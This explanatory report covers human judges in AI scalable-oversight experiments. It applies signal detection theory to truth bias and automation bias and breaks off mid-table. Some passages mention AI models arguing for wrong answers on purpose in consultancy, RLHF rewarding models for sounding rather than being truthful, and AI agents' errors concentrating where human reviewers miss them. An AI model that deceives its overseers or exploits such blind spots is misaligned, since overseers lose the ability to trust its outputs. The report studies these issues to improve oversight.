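# Bias in Human Judgments of AI-Generated Claims and Its Effect on Oversight Experiments

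## What does a human judge do in an oversight experiment, and what errors can the judge make?

An oversight experiment tests whether a person, called the judge, can tell when an AI system is wrong. The judge reads a claim made by the AI, may question the AI or look things up, and then decides whether the claim is true. The experimenter knows the correct answer (the ground truth) but hides it from the judge. Afterwards, the experimenter can count how often the judge accepted false claims and rejected true ones.

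The direction of a judge's errors matters because judges may lean toward answering "true". A judge with this bias accepts false claims, and the experimenter may then credit or blame the oversight method for the effects of a bias the judge already had.

### Why human judgments of AI output matter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human judgments to train a language model. People score or rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people scoring cannot tell true answers from false ones, this procedure teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Developers still use preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary*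 (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text for reinforcement learning, though preferences can come from other AI models as well as from people.

Judging a model's output gets harder as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that would let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI, for instance with help from a second AI. Researchers need experiments to find out whether these methods work, so they also use human judgments to evaluate the methods themselves.

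People also oversee AI systems already in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

### Questions with hidden answers

A reader commenting on UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could verify a human error rate by experiment when many of the questions we would want people to answer have no source of ground truth. Experimenters get round this by choosing questions whose answers are already known. They must also make sure the judge cannot answer these questions without help, since a judge who knows the answer does not need oversight methods.

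An experiment can withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the AI or human expert could read but the judge could not. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge hardly helps. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time, so the questions are difficult but have a clear answer.

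Another way to create a gap between judge and AI is to pick a field the judge does not know. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with one right and one wrong answer. They wrote the Lojban questions from scratch and reworded the others so that a web search would not directly give the answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap should ideally come from differences in ability as well as in information, because people will face that kind of gap with very capable systems.

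Here is a made-up example of a surgical question. A six-week-old baby has vomited forcefully after every feed for days, because a thickened muscle blocks the outlet of the stomach. Has the baby's blood become too acidic or too alkaline? The textbook answer is too alkaline, because the baby loses stomach acid each time it vomits. Few people without medical training know this, and there is a decent argument for the wrong answer, because dehydration and hunger both tend to make blood more acidic.

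### The set-ups

In the simplest task, the judge reads a single claim, such as "the baby's blood is too acidic", with or without an explanation, and answers true or false.

In consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced, one AI argues for one of the two answers and the judge questions it before choosing. The AI's answer is assigned at random, so it defends the correct one half of the time. If it is assigned "too acidic", it will emphasise dehydration and leave out stomach acid. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF that deliberately includes dishonesty. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran consultancy on both the correct and the incorrect answer, as did Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were AI models, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores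 exactly 50 per cent.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the AI is, which may be very often. Recchia and colleagues used questions on which their model was right 75 per cent of the time and told judges that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They prefer this version because it resembles a practical situation that worries them, in which an evaluator who knows what a generally reliable system has said may find it hard to look at the question afresh. Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy in 2024, also wanted to train the AI to convince the judge. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues included that training, so their tests are milder.

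In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, each can attack what the other has written, and the judge picks an answer. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues gave each debater 150 words per round and a consultant, which argues alone, 300, so that judges read the same amount either way. A quotation tool marked which passages really came from the story.

"Sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is an experimental design that can use any of these methods. The model is more capable than the non-experts in the experiment but less capable than the experts. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they trust the result, and the experts then check it. In the example of the baby's blood, people without medical training would question the model and surgeons would check the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues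 (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with an answer key instead of experts. They excluded from their results one participant per task who had done better than the model, because such a person would be a poor stand-in for a non-expert.

Judges often give a probability instead of a plain verdict. Michael and colleagues scored theirs by

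$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to go on for another round. A judge who continues twice and ends with 70 per cent on the right answer scores about −0.61. One who ends with 10 per cent on it scores about −3.42. Over many questions, the best way to score well is to report one's real degree of belief. Experimenters can still turn probabilities into verdicts: Recchia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the judge gave it more than 50 per cent, and as half correct at exactly 50.

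### The four outcomes and the error rates

A claim is true or false, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Suppose that a judge sees 40 claims, half of them true:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 18 (hits) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Claim is false | 8 (false positives) | 12 (correct rejections) | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The false-negative rate is the share of true claims that the judge rejects, 2 of 20, or 10 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of false claims that the judge accepts, 8 of 20, or 40 per cent. The base rate is the share of all claims that are true, 20 of 40, or 50 per cent. This judge accepted 26 claims, although only 20 were true.

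The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of accepted claims that are false, which for the judge above is 8 of 26, or 31 per cent. That share depends on the base rate, and so does accuracy. The judge is right on 30 of 40 claims, or 75 per cent. If 30 of the claims were true and 10 false, the same hit rate and false-positive rate would give an accuracy of 82.5 per cent, although the judge would be no better at the task. Assessing a judge therefore requires both the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Together they also allow sensitivity (how well the judge tells true claims from false ones) to be measured separately from the criterion (how true a claim must seem before the judge accepts it).

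In consultancy, a judge who chooses the answer the AI defends is counted as accepting its claim. In a debate, the judge chooses between two opposing claims, so every wrong verdict accepts a false claim and rejects a true one.

The names of the two errors vary between fields. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares automated evaluators with human labels, uses "false pass" for what this report calls a false positive and "false fail" for a false negative. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reverses the definitions because its AI judge's job is to flag errors. A flag is the positive result, so a false positive is a sound answer that the judge flagged. Anyone comparing studies has to convert such figures first.

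### Where an excess of "true" answers can come from

Suppose a judge accepts the claim that the baby's blood is too acidic. At least four different habits could have led to this decision, and the table of outcomes looks the same for all of them.

Truth bias is a tendency to answer "true" whether or not the claim is true. A judge with this bias believes a claim from any source unless something in it sounds wrong. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and it depends on the form of the question more than on its content. Changing the wording distinguishes the two. When asked "Is this claim false?", a judge with truth bias says no, while an acquiescent judge says yes and so rejects a claim they would have accepted if asked whether it was true.

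Recchia and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts them. A judge with this bias accepts the claim "too acidic" because a computer produced it, and skims the paragraph about stomach acid. The effect should be smaller if the experimenter attributes the same claim to a person.

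The same paper describes confirmation bias as a more general tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and undervalue information that conflicts with them. For example, the judge sees the AI's answer, thinks it is probably right, searches for "dehydration acidic blood", finds a page that agrees, and becomes more certain. If the judge had started out distrusting the AI, the same bias would have led to too many "false" answers.

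Distinguishing the four causes is useful in practice because they suggest different remedies, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing. An experimenter can balance the wording of questions to reduce acquiescence, and can hide the source of a claim to reduce automation bias. To reduce confirmation bias, the judge could do the research before seeing the AI's answer. None of these remedies obviously helps with truth bias, where it makes more sense to warn judges that many of the claims are false or to have them choose between two competing claims.

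These errors can overlap. A judge may trust the AI because it is a machine, and that trust may then affect how the judge reads the evidence. Leaning toward "true" is not always a mistake in reasoning. A judge who knows that the AI is right three times in four has good reason to start closer to "true", although false claims still get through.

### What each error costs

After a judge accepts an answer, usually nobody checks it again, so later work builds on any false answer the judge accepted. In training, accepting a false answer also rewards the model for giving it. When a judge rejects a true answer, the question stays open and somebody may still find the mistake. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that a weak judge's most important task in training may be to notice when the stronger model is wrong.

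Accepting a false claim is most serious when the claim concerns safety. Recchia and colleagues imagine an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful in claiming to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. The evaluator already half believes the claim because the model is so often right about other things. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, warns that if AI agents carry out safety research that people judge badly, the result could be a convincing but misleading safety assessment, and developers could unintentionally release a misaligned system. The paper adds that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then underestimate how often reviewers miss the agents' mistakes.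 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol to limit false positives, in which acceptance depends only on checks that each have a bounded chance of passing a false claim.

Still, a judge who eliminates false positives by rejecting everything gets no use out of the AI. False negatives waste correct answers, especially where the AI knows more than the judge, and in training they penalise the model for being right. Gaube and colleagues observe that human intervention can add errors, and the most demanding form of oversight in their framework requires people to intervene when outputs are wrong and trust the system when it is working well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes AI overseers that also produce false negatives, confidently rejecting correct work, a fault that accuracy figures alone do not reveal.

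Whether it is worse to accept a false claim or reject a true one depends on the claim. A doctor who accepts the wrong answer, "too acidic," may treat the baby in the wrong direction, while one who distrusts the correct answer orders another blood test and loses some time.

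## How does a lean toward "true" turn into false positives?

A judge may accept many false claims because of poor sensitivity (difficulty telling true claims from false ones) or a low criterion (requiring little evidence before answering "true"). Signal detection theory is a mathematical model that separates these two explanations. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces it to work in the 1950s on signals sent through noisy communication channels. Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) gives a medical example. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Signal detection theory helped explain that they disagreed partly because some required less evidence than others before calling an image abnormal.

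### Impressions and thresholds

Suppose the judge reads the claim that the baby's blood is too acidic. They consider the explanation, whatever they remember from school and perhaps how sure the AI sounds, and form an overall impression of how true the claim is. Signal detection theory represents this impression as a single number. True claims produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary, so some false claims seem truer than some true ones. The judge accepts every claim whose number is above their threshold.

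In the standard version of the model, the numbers for true claims and the numbers for false claims each form a bell curve (a normal distribution). Both curves have the same standard deviation, which is the unit of measurement. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, so a judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell true from false. If zero lies halfway between the averages, true claims average d′/2 and false claims average −d′/2. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold on this scale. A judge with c = 0 makes both kinds of error at the same rate. A judge with a negative c also accepts some claims that seem more like a typical false claim than a typical true one, which is the lean toward "true".

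The two rates are then

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

The function Φ(z) (Φ is the Greek capital phi) gives the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations above the average, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The judge accepts the claims that lie above the threshold. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share of claims accepted is Φ of the number in the brackets, which is how far the average claim lies above the threshold.

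Two judges can have the same sensitivity, d′ = 1, but different thresholds. The neutral judge has a threshold of 0. The average true claim lies half a unit above it and the average false claim half a unit below, so this judge accepts Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent, of true claims and Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent, of false ones. The lenient judge has a threshold of −0.5. The average true claim lies a full unit above it and the average false claim lies exactly on it, so this judge accepts 84 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones.

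The judges disagree only about claims with impressions between −0.5 and 0. That range contains 15 per cent of all true claims and 19 per cent of all false ones, and the lenient judge accepts all of them. No threshold would let this judge keep the extra true claims without the extra false ones. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the hit rate can rise while the false-positive rate falls only if the two curves overlap less, which means raising d′.

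We can't tell from a negative c why the judge leans toward "true". *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, which applies the model to monkeys' choices, notes that shifting the evidence one way has the same effect as shifting the threshold the other way. If confident prose made every claim seem half a unit truer to the neutral judge, that judge would also accept 84 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones.

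Studies define c differently, so readers who compare them should check each definition. Landy measures c from the average of the false claims (in his terms, the trials without a signal), so subtracting d′/2 gives the c used here. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out a minus sign, which makes negative values mean a lean toward "no". The sign also flips when a study counts detecting an error as the positive result, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) do in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In *Deceptively simple*, a study of lie detection, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) count "lie" as the positive answer but describe a negative c as a truth bias. By their own formula, a negative c is a lean toward "lie". This fits their results, since their participants had an average c of −0.086 and called only 46.7 per cent of statements truthful.

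### Percent correct

With a base rate of p, the share of correct answers is

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{hit rate} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

Here is how the two judges score on sets with different shares of true claims:

| | 25% of claims true | 50% true | 75% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge (c = 0) | 69% correct | 69% correct | 69% correct |
| Lenient judge (c = −0.5) | 59% correct | 67% correct | 76% correct |

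The neutral judge does equally well on true and false claims, so the mix of the two makes no difference. The lenient judge gains 17 points from the left column to the right. This judge would seem more skilled than the neutral judge to someone who saw only the right column, and less skilled to someone who saw only the left.

A lean toward "true" can distort comparisons between oversight methods. Suppose a new method only makes judges more lenient, moving their decision criterion from 0 to −0.5. On a set with 75 per cent true claims, the method appears to help because accuracy rises from 69 to 76 per cent, although judges now accept half of the false claims instead of under a third. On a set with 25 per cent true claims, the same method appears to do harm.

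Wright and colleagues make this criticism of percent correct for sets with unequal numbers of true and false messages. An equal split helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, as an example in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows. Two people try to recognise faces they have seen before in a set that is half old faces and half new ones. One accepts 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones, and scores 84 per cent. The other accepts 98 per cent of the old faces and 50 per cent of the new ones, and scores 74 per cent. Both have a d′ of 2, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from their different thresholds.

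A common correction, subtracting the false-positive rate from the hit rate, doesn't remove the threshold's influence either. The neutral judge scores 38 points and the lenient judge 34, though they are equally sensitive.

An equal split also makes small leans hard to notice, because accuracy is highest at c = 0 and hardly changes close to its maximum. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report an experiment in which this matters. They analysed 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. In the three designs with recommendations, people's thresholds for answering that the theme was present were lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than those of people working alone. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. (Thresholds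 were high to begin with, around 1.16, so the recommendations made people less strict without making them lenient.)

A shift of 0.34 toward "true" would raise the neutral judge's false-positive rate from 31 to 44 per cent, but it would lower accuracy on an evenly split set by only one point, from 69 to 68 per cent. An experiment would need a great many judgments to detect a drop that small.

### When is a lean a mistake?

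The lenient judge gets more answers right on the set with 75 per cent true claims, even though its leniency may seem like a mistake. Where should the threshold be to get as many correct answers as possible?

Lowering the threshold slightly adds some correct answers, because the judge accepts a few more true claims, and loses some, because the judge also accepts a few more false ones. At the best threshold the gain and the loss are equal. Writing φ for the height of the bell curve, this means

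$$p\,\varphi\left(c - \frac{d'}{2}\right) = (1 - p)\,\varphi\left(c + \frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

When we divide one height by the other, most terms cancel and the ratio is $e^{d'c}$. So $e^{d'c} = (1-p)/p$, and

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1 - p}{p}$$

Landy reaches the same result but starts from the probability that a signal is present given the evidence. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals' choices, also places the best threshold where the two curves cross, once each curve is scaled by how often its category occurs and how often it earns a reward.

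When half of the claims are true, the logarithm is zero and the neutral judge has the best threshold. When 75 per cent are true and d′ = 1, the best threshold is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. A judge with this threshold accepts about 95 per cent of true claims and 73 per cent of false ones, and is right 78 per cent of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible on this set with that sensitivity.

The claim about the baby shows why such a low threshold makes sense. Suppose the AI is right three times in four, so the judge starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the claim is true. The explanation for "too acidic" seems a little weak, and the judge's impression is −0.8. With d′ = 1, true claims produce this impression about 0.45 times as often as false claims do ($e^{-0.8}$ ≈ 0.45). The odds fall to about 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57 per cent. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should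 therefore accept the claim, even though the explanation counted against it. The baby's blood is in fact too alkaline, so the judge has accepted a false claim by making a reasonable decision.

A threshold of −0.5 may therefore be too low, too high or right. With d′ = 1, it gives the most correct answers when about 62 per cent of the claims are true. If half of them are true, the lenient judge leans too far toward "true", and if three-quarters are true, not far enough. People often make the second error. According to Landy, studies typically find that when one category is more common, or one answer earns a larger reward, people move their thresholds in the right direction but not as far as the theoretical optimum. One proposed explanation is that people work with distorted probabilities. Another is that the noise in their impressions does not follow a bell curve, in which case their thresholds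 might be optimal after all.

A judge can also reason well from a wrong base rate. Someone who expects the AI to be right three times in four will choose a threshold of −1.1. If the experimenter makes half of the claims false without telling the judge, this judge gets only 61 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the neutral judge. The error comes from the expectation, so telling the judge the true base rate should help.

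Because d′ is in the formula's denominator, the best threshold moves further when a judge is worse at telling true claims from false ones. When 75 per cent of claims are true, a judge with d′ = 2 gets the most answers right by accepting 33 per cent of false claims, while a judge with d′ = 0.5 does so by accepting 97 per cent. This is a problem for oversight because its methods are meant to help judges who know little about the subject, and those judges get the most answers right by agreeing with nearly everything.

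### Unequal costs

So far both errors have counted the same. Suppose instead that accepting a false claim is k times as bad as rejecting a true one, and that correct answers cost nothing. The threshold that minimises the total cost is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\left(\ln\frac{1 - p}{p} + \ln k\right)$$

The best threshold is the sum of a base-rate term and a cost term. At a base rate of 75 per cent, a k of 3 exactly cancels the lean toward "true" that the base rate justifies, and the best threshold returns to 0. With a k of 10, it rises to about 1.2, and the judge should accept a claim only if it is more than 91 per cent likely to be true.

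Landy illustrates a conflict between the two terms with an airport baggage screener. Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless suitcase, so the screener should be quick to flag a bag as suspicious. But hardly any bags contain bombs, which is a reason to be slow to flag one. A person overseeing a mostly reliable AI faces a similar conflict, because the AI's record is a reason to accept its claims, but the harm from a false claim about safety is a reason to be cautious. Landy adds that people seem poor at choosing the best threshold when one category is much rarer than the other.

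People adjust their thresholds to the stakes. Stanislaw and Todorov report that instructions to juries about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty from innocent defendants. Juries also require more evidence when the penalty is severe. An experimenter who pays judges for each correct answer in effect tells them that both kinds of error are equally bad, which may not be true of the oversight the experiment is meant to represent.

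The next table lists the best thresholds under four different standards, all for a judge with d′ = 1 and a set in which 75 per cent of claims are true:

| What the judge is aiming for | Threshold c | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates on true and false claims | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| As many correct answers as possible | −1.1 | 95% | 73% | 78% |
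| Lowest cost if a false positive is 10 times as bad | 1.2 | 24% | 4% | 42% |
| Catching 90% of false claims | 0.8 | 39% | 10% | 52% |

When some errors do more harm than others, a judge can be wrong more often than a coin flip and still be making the best possible decisions. The most accurate judge, meanwhile, adds little as an overseer. Of 100 claims, 25 of them false, this judge catches about 7 of the false ones and wrongly rejects 4 true ones. It is therefore right about 78 times, while someone who accepted every claim without reading it would be right 75 times.

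The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If 90 per cent of its claims are true, the accuracy-maximising judge accepts 96 per cent of the false ones and scores 90.1 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points more than a judge who accepts everything. A judge scored on percent correct therefore has almost no reason to check.

Oversight is usually meant to reduce risk rather than maximize accuracy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) treats risk reduction as its main objective, and Langer and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using AI. By that standard the false-positive rate matters a great deal, and a lean toward "true" that maximizes accuracy can defeat the purpose of having a judge. So anyone who calls a judge "biased" because c is negative also has to say whether the judge departs from equal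 error rates, from the most accurate threshold or from the threshold that minimizes the harm from errors. Calculating either of those thresholds requires a base rate, and the last also requires a value for k.

A stricter threshold also leads judges to reject more true claims. To catch 90 per cent of false claims, a judge with d′ = 1 has to reject 61 per cent of the true ones, while a judge with d′ = 2 has to reject only 24 per cent. This is a good argument for oversight methods that raise sensitivity, and for testing whether they do so or only move the threshold.

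### Where the model can fail

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the two curves are bell-shaped and have equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if either part is wrong, d′ changes with the judge's lean even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. They consider equal spread especially doubtful, and it cannot be tested with true-or-false answers alone.

The assumption of equal spread might fail for claims made by an AI. Some false claims are absurd and others very persuasive, so false claims may vary more than true ones. Suppose that the averages stay half a unit on either side of zero but false claims have twice the spread. The usual formula would then give a judge a d′ of 0.75 with a threshold of 0, and 1.25 with a threshold of −1. The experimenter would mistake the judge's greater leniency for greater skill.

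Landy points out that when the spreads are unequal, the curves cross twice and a single threshold is no longer the best rule. In this example, with equal numbers of true and false claims, the best judge accepts impressions between about −0.7 and 2.3 and rejects the rest. The most convincing claims, those above 2.3, are more likely to be false than true. The general rule of comparing how likely an impression is for a true claim and for a false one still works, but the formula for c does not.

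The model also assumes that everything the judge notices about a claim reduces to one number, but how well a claim fits the facts and how well it is written can vary separately. An AI trained to persuade might improve the writing without making its claims any truer, and a d′ measured on ordinary claims would then be a poor guide to how well the judge assesses that AI's claims. Mixing subjects causes a related problem. Suppose a neutral judge has a d′ of 2 on surgery and 0 on Lojban, and answers equally many questions on each. The combined results give a d′ of about 0.9, which is slightly below the average of the two and doesn't describe the judge's ability in either subject.

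The threshold may also vary. Landy cites experiments in which people's thresholds drifted within a block of trials. Random variation of this kind makes sensitivity look lower than it is. If the threshold varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true d′ of 1 is measured as about 0.9.

A more basic objection is that judges may not have graded impressions. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) discusses a rival model in which the judge either knows whether a claim is true or guesses, and a lean is a tendency to guess "true". In this model, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate is the share of claims for which the judge knows the answer. By this measure, the neutral judge knows the answer for 38 per cent of claims and the lenient judge for 34 per cent, so the two are no longer equally skilled.

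Schmidt and Heck compare two models of why people more often believe statements they have seen before. In one, repetition affects only the guesses people make when they don't know the answer, so it doesn't change their ability to tell true from false. In the other, repetition can lead people to answer "true" without using what they know, which reduces that ability. Three experiments that varied the share of true statements supported the second model. But the first could still explain the results if people know different amounts about true and false statements, which is hard to rule out. Similarly, judges of AI claims who lean toward "true" might still use what they know, or the lean might keep them from using it. The hit rate and the false-positive rate are simple counts, so they don't depend on which model is right.

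## Do people lean toward judging claims true, and does the lean hold for claims made by AI?

The neutral and lenient judges in the examples so far were hypothetical. Psychologists have measured where real people set their thresholds, mostly by asking them whether another person is lying. On average, people lean slightly toward judging statements true. Experiments on claims from AI are fewer and harder to compare. People adopt many of an AI's suggestions, but they resist its judgments that somebody is lying.

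### Judging whether a person is lying

In a lie-detection experiment, people tell the truth or lie about something, such as whether they liked a film, and judges classify each message as true or false. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than 200 such studies. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015), judges without special training were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 61 per cent of true messages but only 47 per cent of lies, and they called about 57 per cent of all messages true.

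That is a hit rate of 61 per cent and a false-positive rate of 53 per cent. For these averages, the bell-curve model gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −0.18. Judges with the same sensitivity and no lean would have believed 46 per cent of the lies, so the lean explains only about 7 of the 53 percentage points. The judges believed the other lies because they could hardly tell them from true messages.

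This may be due more to the messages than to the people judging them. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) cites later meta-analyses which concluded that liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike for observers to tell them apart well. It also reports that law-enforcement officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices.

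Experience seems to affect the lean. Schindler and Reinhard cite studies in which teachers leaned toward "true" while police officers and prisoners leaned toward "lie". Police work may make people want more evidence before believing someone, without making them better at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo likewise found no relation between judges' overall accuracy and their lean.

### Why people believe one another

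Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) explains the lean by proposing that people assume honesty because deception is uncommon and comes mainly from a few prolific liars. Under the theory, people become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency, a hidden motive or a warning from someone else (summarised in Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*).

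Schindler and Reinhard put more weight on the consequences of each error. Wrongly calling a friend a liar can end the friendship, whereas a police officer may think it much worse to believe a liar than to suspect an honest person. They tried to change how serious these errors seemed in an experiment with 156 German participants, who each judged 24 filmed messages. Some participants first wrote about their own death, which earlier research had linked to a stronger concern for social norms, and others wrote about watching television. Some also read a short text on the importance of honesty. Among those who read the text, participants who had written about death called 51.5 per cent of messages true, compared with 54.9 per cent for those who had written about television. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, although the interaction between the two treatments was. The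 experiment is weak evidence that the consequences of errors explain the lean toward judging claims true, and even if the effect is real, it is only a few percentage points.

Levine's theory concerns the base rate, and Schindler and Reinhard's account concerns how much each kind of error matters. These are the two terms in the formula for the best threshold. If people in these experiments had applied their everyday expectation of honesty, they should have leaned much further toward judging messages true. A judge with a d′ of 0.2 who thinks that just 55 per cent of messages are true gets the most answers right with a threshold of about −1, which means believing 81 per cent of lies. Bond and DePaulo's judges believed 53 per cent. Perhaps they expected more lies in a laboratory than in daily life, since experimenters usually mention that some messages are false. They may also have moved their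 thresholds less than would be best, as people often do.

The explanations lead to different predictions for claims from AI. If people lean toward judging claims true because accusing others can damage relationships, the lean should shrink when the speaker is a machine, since telling a chatbot it is wrong carries no such risk. But if the lean comes from expecting most statements to be true, it should remain for as long as the judge thinks the AI is usually right.

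Judging whether someone is lying also differs from judging whether a claim is false. Judges in lie-detection experiments decide whether the speaker is sincere and usually can't check the facts, whereas judges in oversight experiments decide whether the claim is correct, and an AI can be wrong without any intent to deceive. The 57 per cent figure is therefore a starting point for thinking about AI oversight and shouldn't be used in calculations as the expected lean.

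### A study that reported no truth bias

In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) asked 400 people in Poland to argue for and against their own views on subjects such as abortion and immigration, sometimes in writing and sometimes aloud. Three raters read each statement or its transcript and decided whether the person meant it. The researchers concluded that the raters showed no truth bias, and suggested this was because they knew half of the statements were false.

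Their own counts make this doubtful. The raters called 1,874 of 3,468 statements true, or 54 per cent. If every judgment were independent, so large an excess over half would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of .999, as one would expect from a test of whether raters said "true" less than half the time. Schindler and Reinhard's participants called nearly the same share of messages true, 53.4 per cent, and they counted this as a truth bias.

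Five people supplied two-thirds of the judgments, so the judgments were not fully independent, and they are weaker evidence for a lean than the same number of independent judgments would be. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues also tested c directly and found no significant difference from zero. Knowing the base rate may have reduced the raters' lean, but the study is poor evidence that this knowledge removed it.

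### Length, rehearsal and repetition

The Polish raters believed longer statements more often. The statements they judged true averaged 269 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), compared with 170 for those they judged false. This is only a correlation, and people who wrote more may also have argued better. But an earlier experiment by Aldert Vrij and Baxter, described by Cash and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Judges watched 20 true and 20 false statements, half of them detailed descriptions and half short denials. They leaned toward "true" for the descriptions and toward "lie" for the denials, so the same people can lean in opposite directions depending on how the speaker answers.

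Practice also makes a speaker more believable. Cash and colleagues showed 241 students clips of people who described or denied simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. Each speaker had practised some statements three times and given others only once. The students believed practised descriptions more often, whether they were true or false, and were worse at telling the true ones from the false ones.

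An AI in an oversight experiment can easily produce answers that people find believable. In consultancy, it has the same word limit and writes just as fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. If length and polish raise acceptance of AI claims as they do for human claims, they will raise both the hit rate and the false-positive rate.

People tend to believe statements they have seen before, an effect Schmidt and Heck call robust. It appears even when people know the answer, as most do for a statement like "Lyon is the capital of France". A common explanation is fluency: a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. However, attempts to make statements easier to process in other ways, such as changing the visual contrast of the text, have had mixed results, so fluency may be only part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, an AI that restates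 its answer in every round of questioning would expose the judge to it repeatedly.

Wording can affect whether people believe a claim, even when the content stays the same. Schmidt and Heck cite research by Hilbig in which people were more likely to believe a statistic when it was worded negatively. They would more readily believe that 20 per cent of marriages end in divorce within ten years than that 80 per cent last at least that long. An experimenter who words the false claims in a set more negatively than the true ones could mistake this effect for a general lean toward judging claims true.

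Crowd fact-checking studies come closer to an overseer's task, because the judges assess public claims and can look for evidence. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of judgments from non-experts and found that they often matched experts' verdicts. But agreement with experts, like percent correct, may not reveal whether judges lean toward calling claims true or false.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

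In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emission, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored the last seven answers. Three of those seven figures were right and four were wrong, and participants judged about two-thirds of them correctly.

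How often they accepted a wrong figure depended heavily on what was wrong with it:

| The AI's suggestion | Share of participants who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a mistyped number | 18% |
| Wrong because the number belonged to another year or type of emission | about 23% |
| Wrong because it broke one of the rules for counting emissions | 69% |
| Correct, but only specialist knowledge showed why | 21% |

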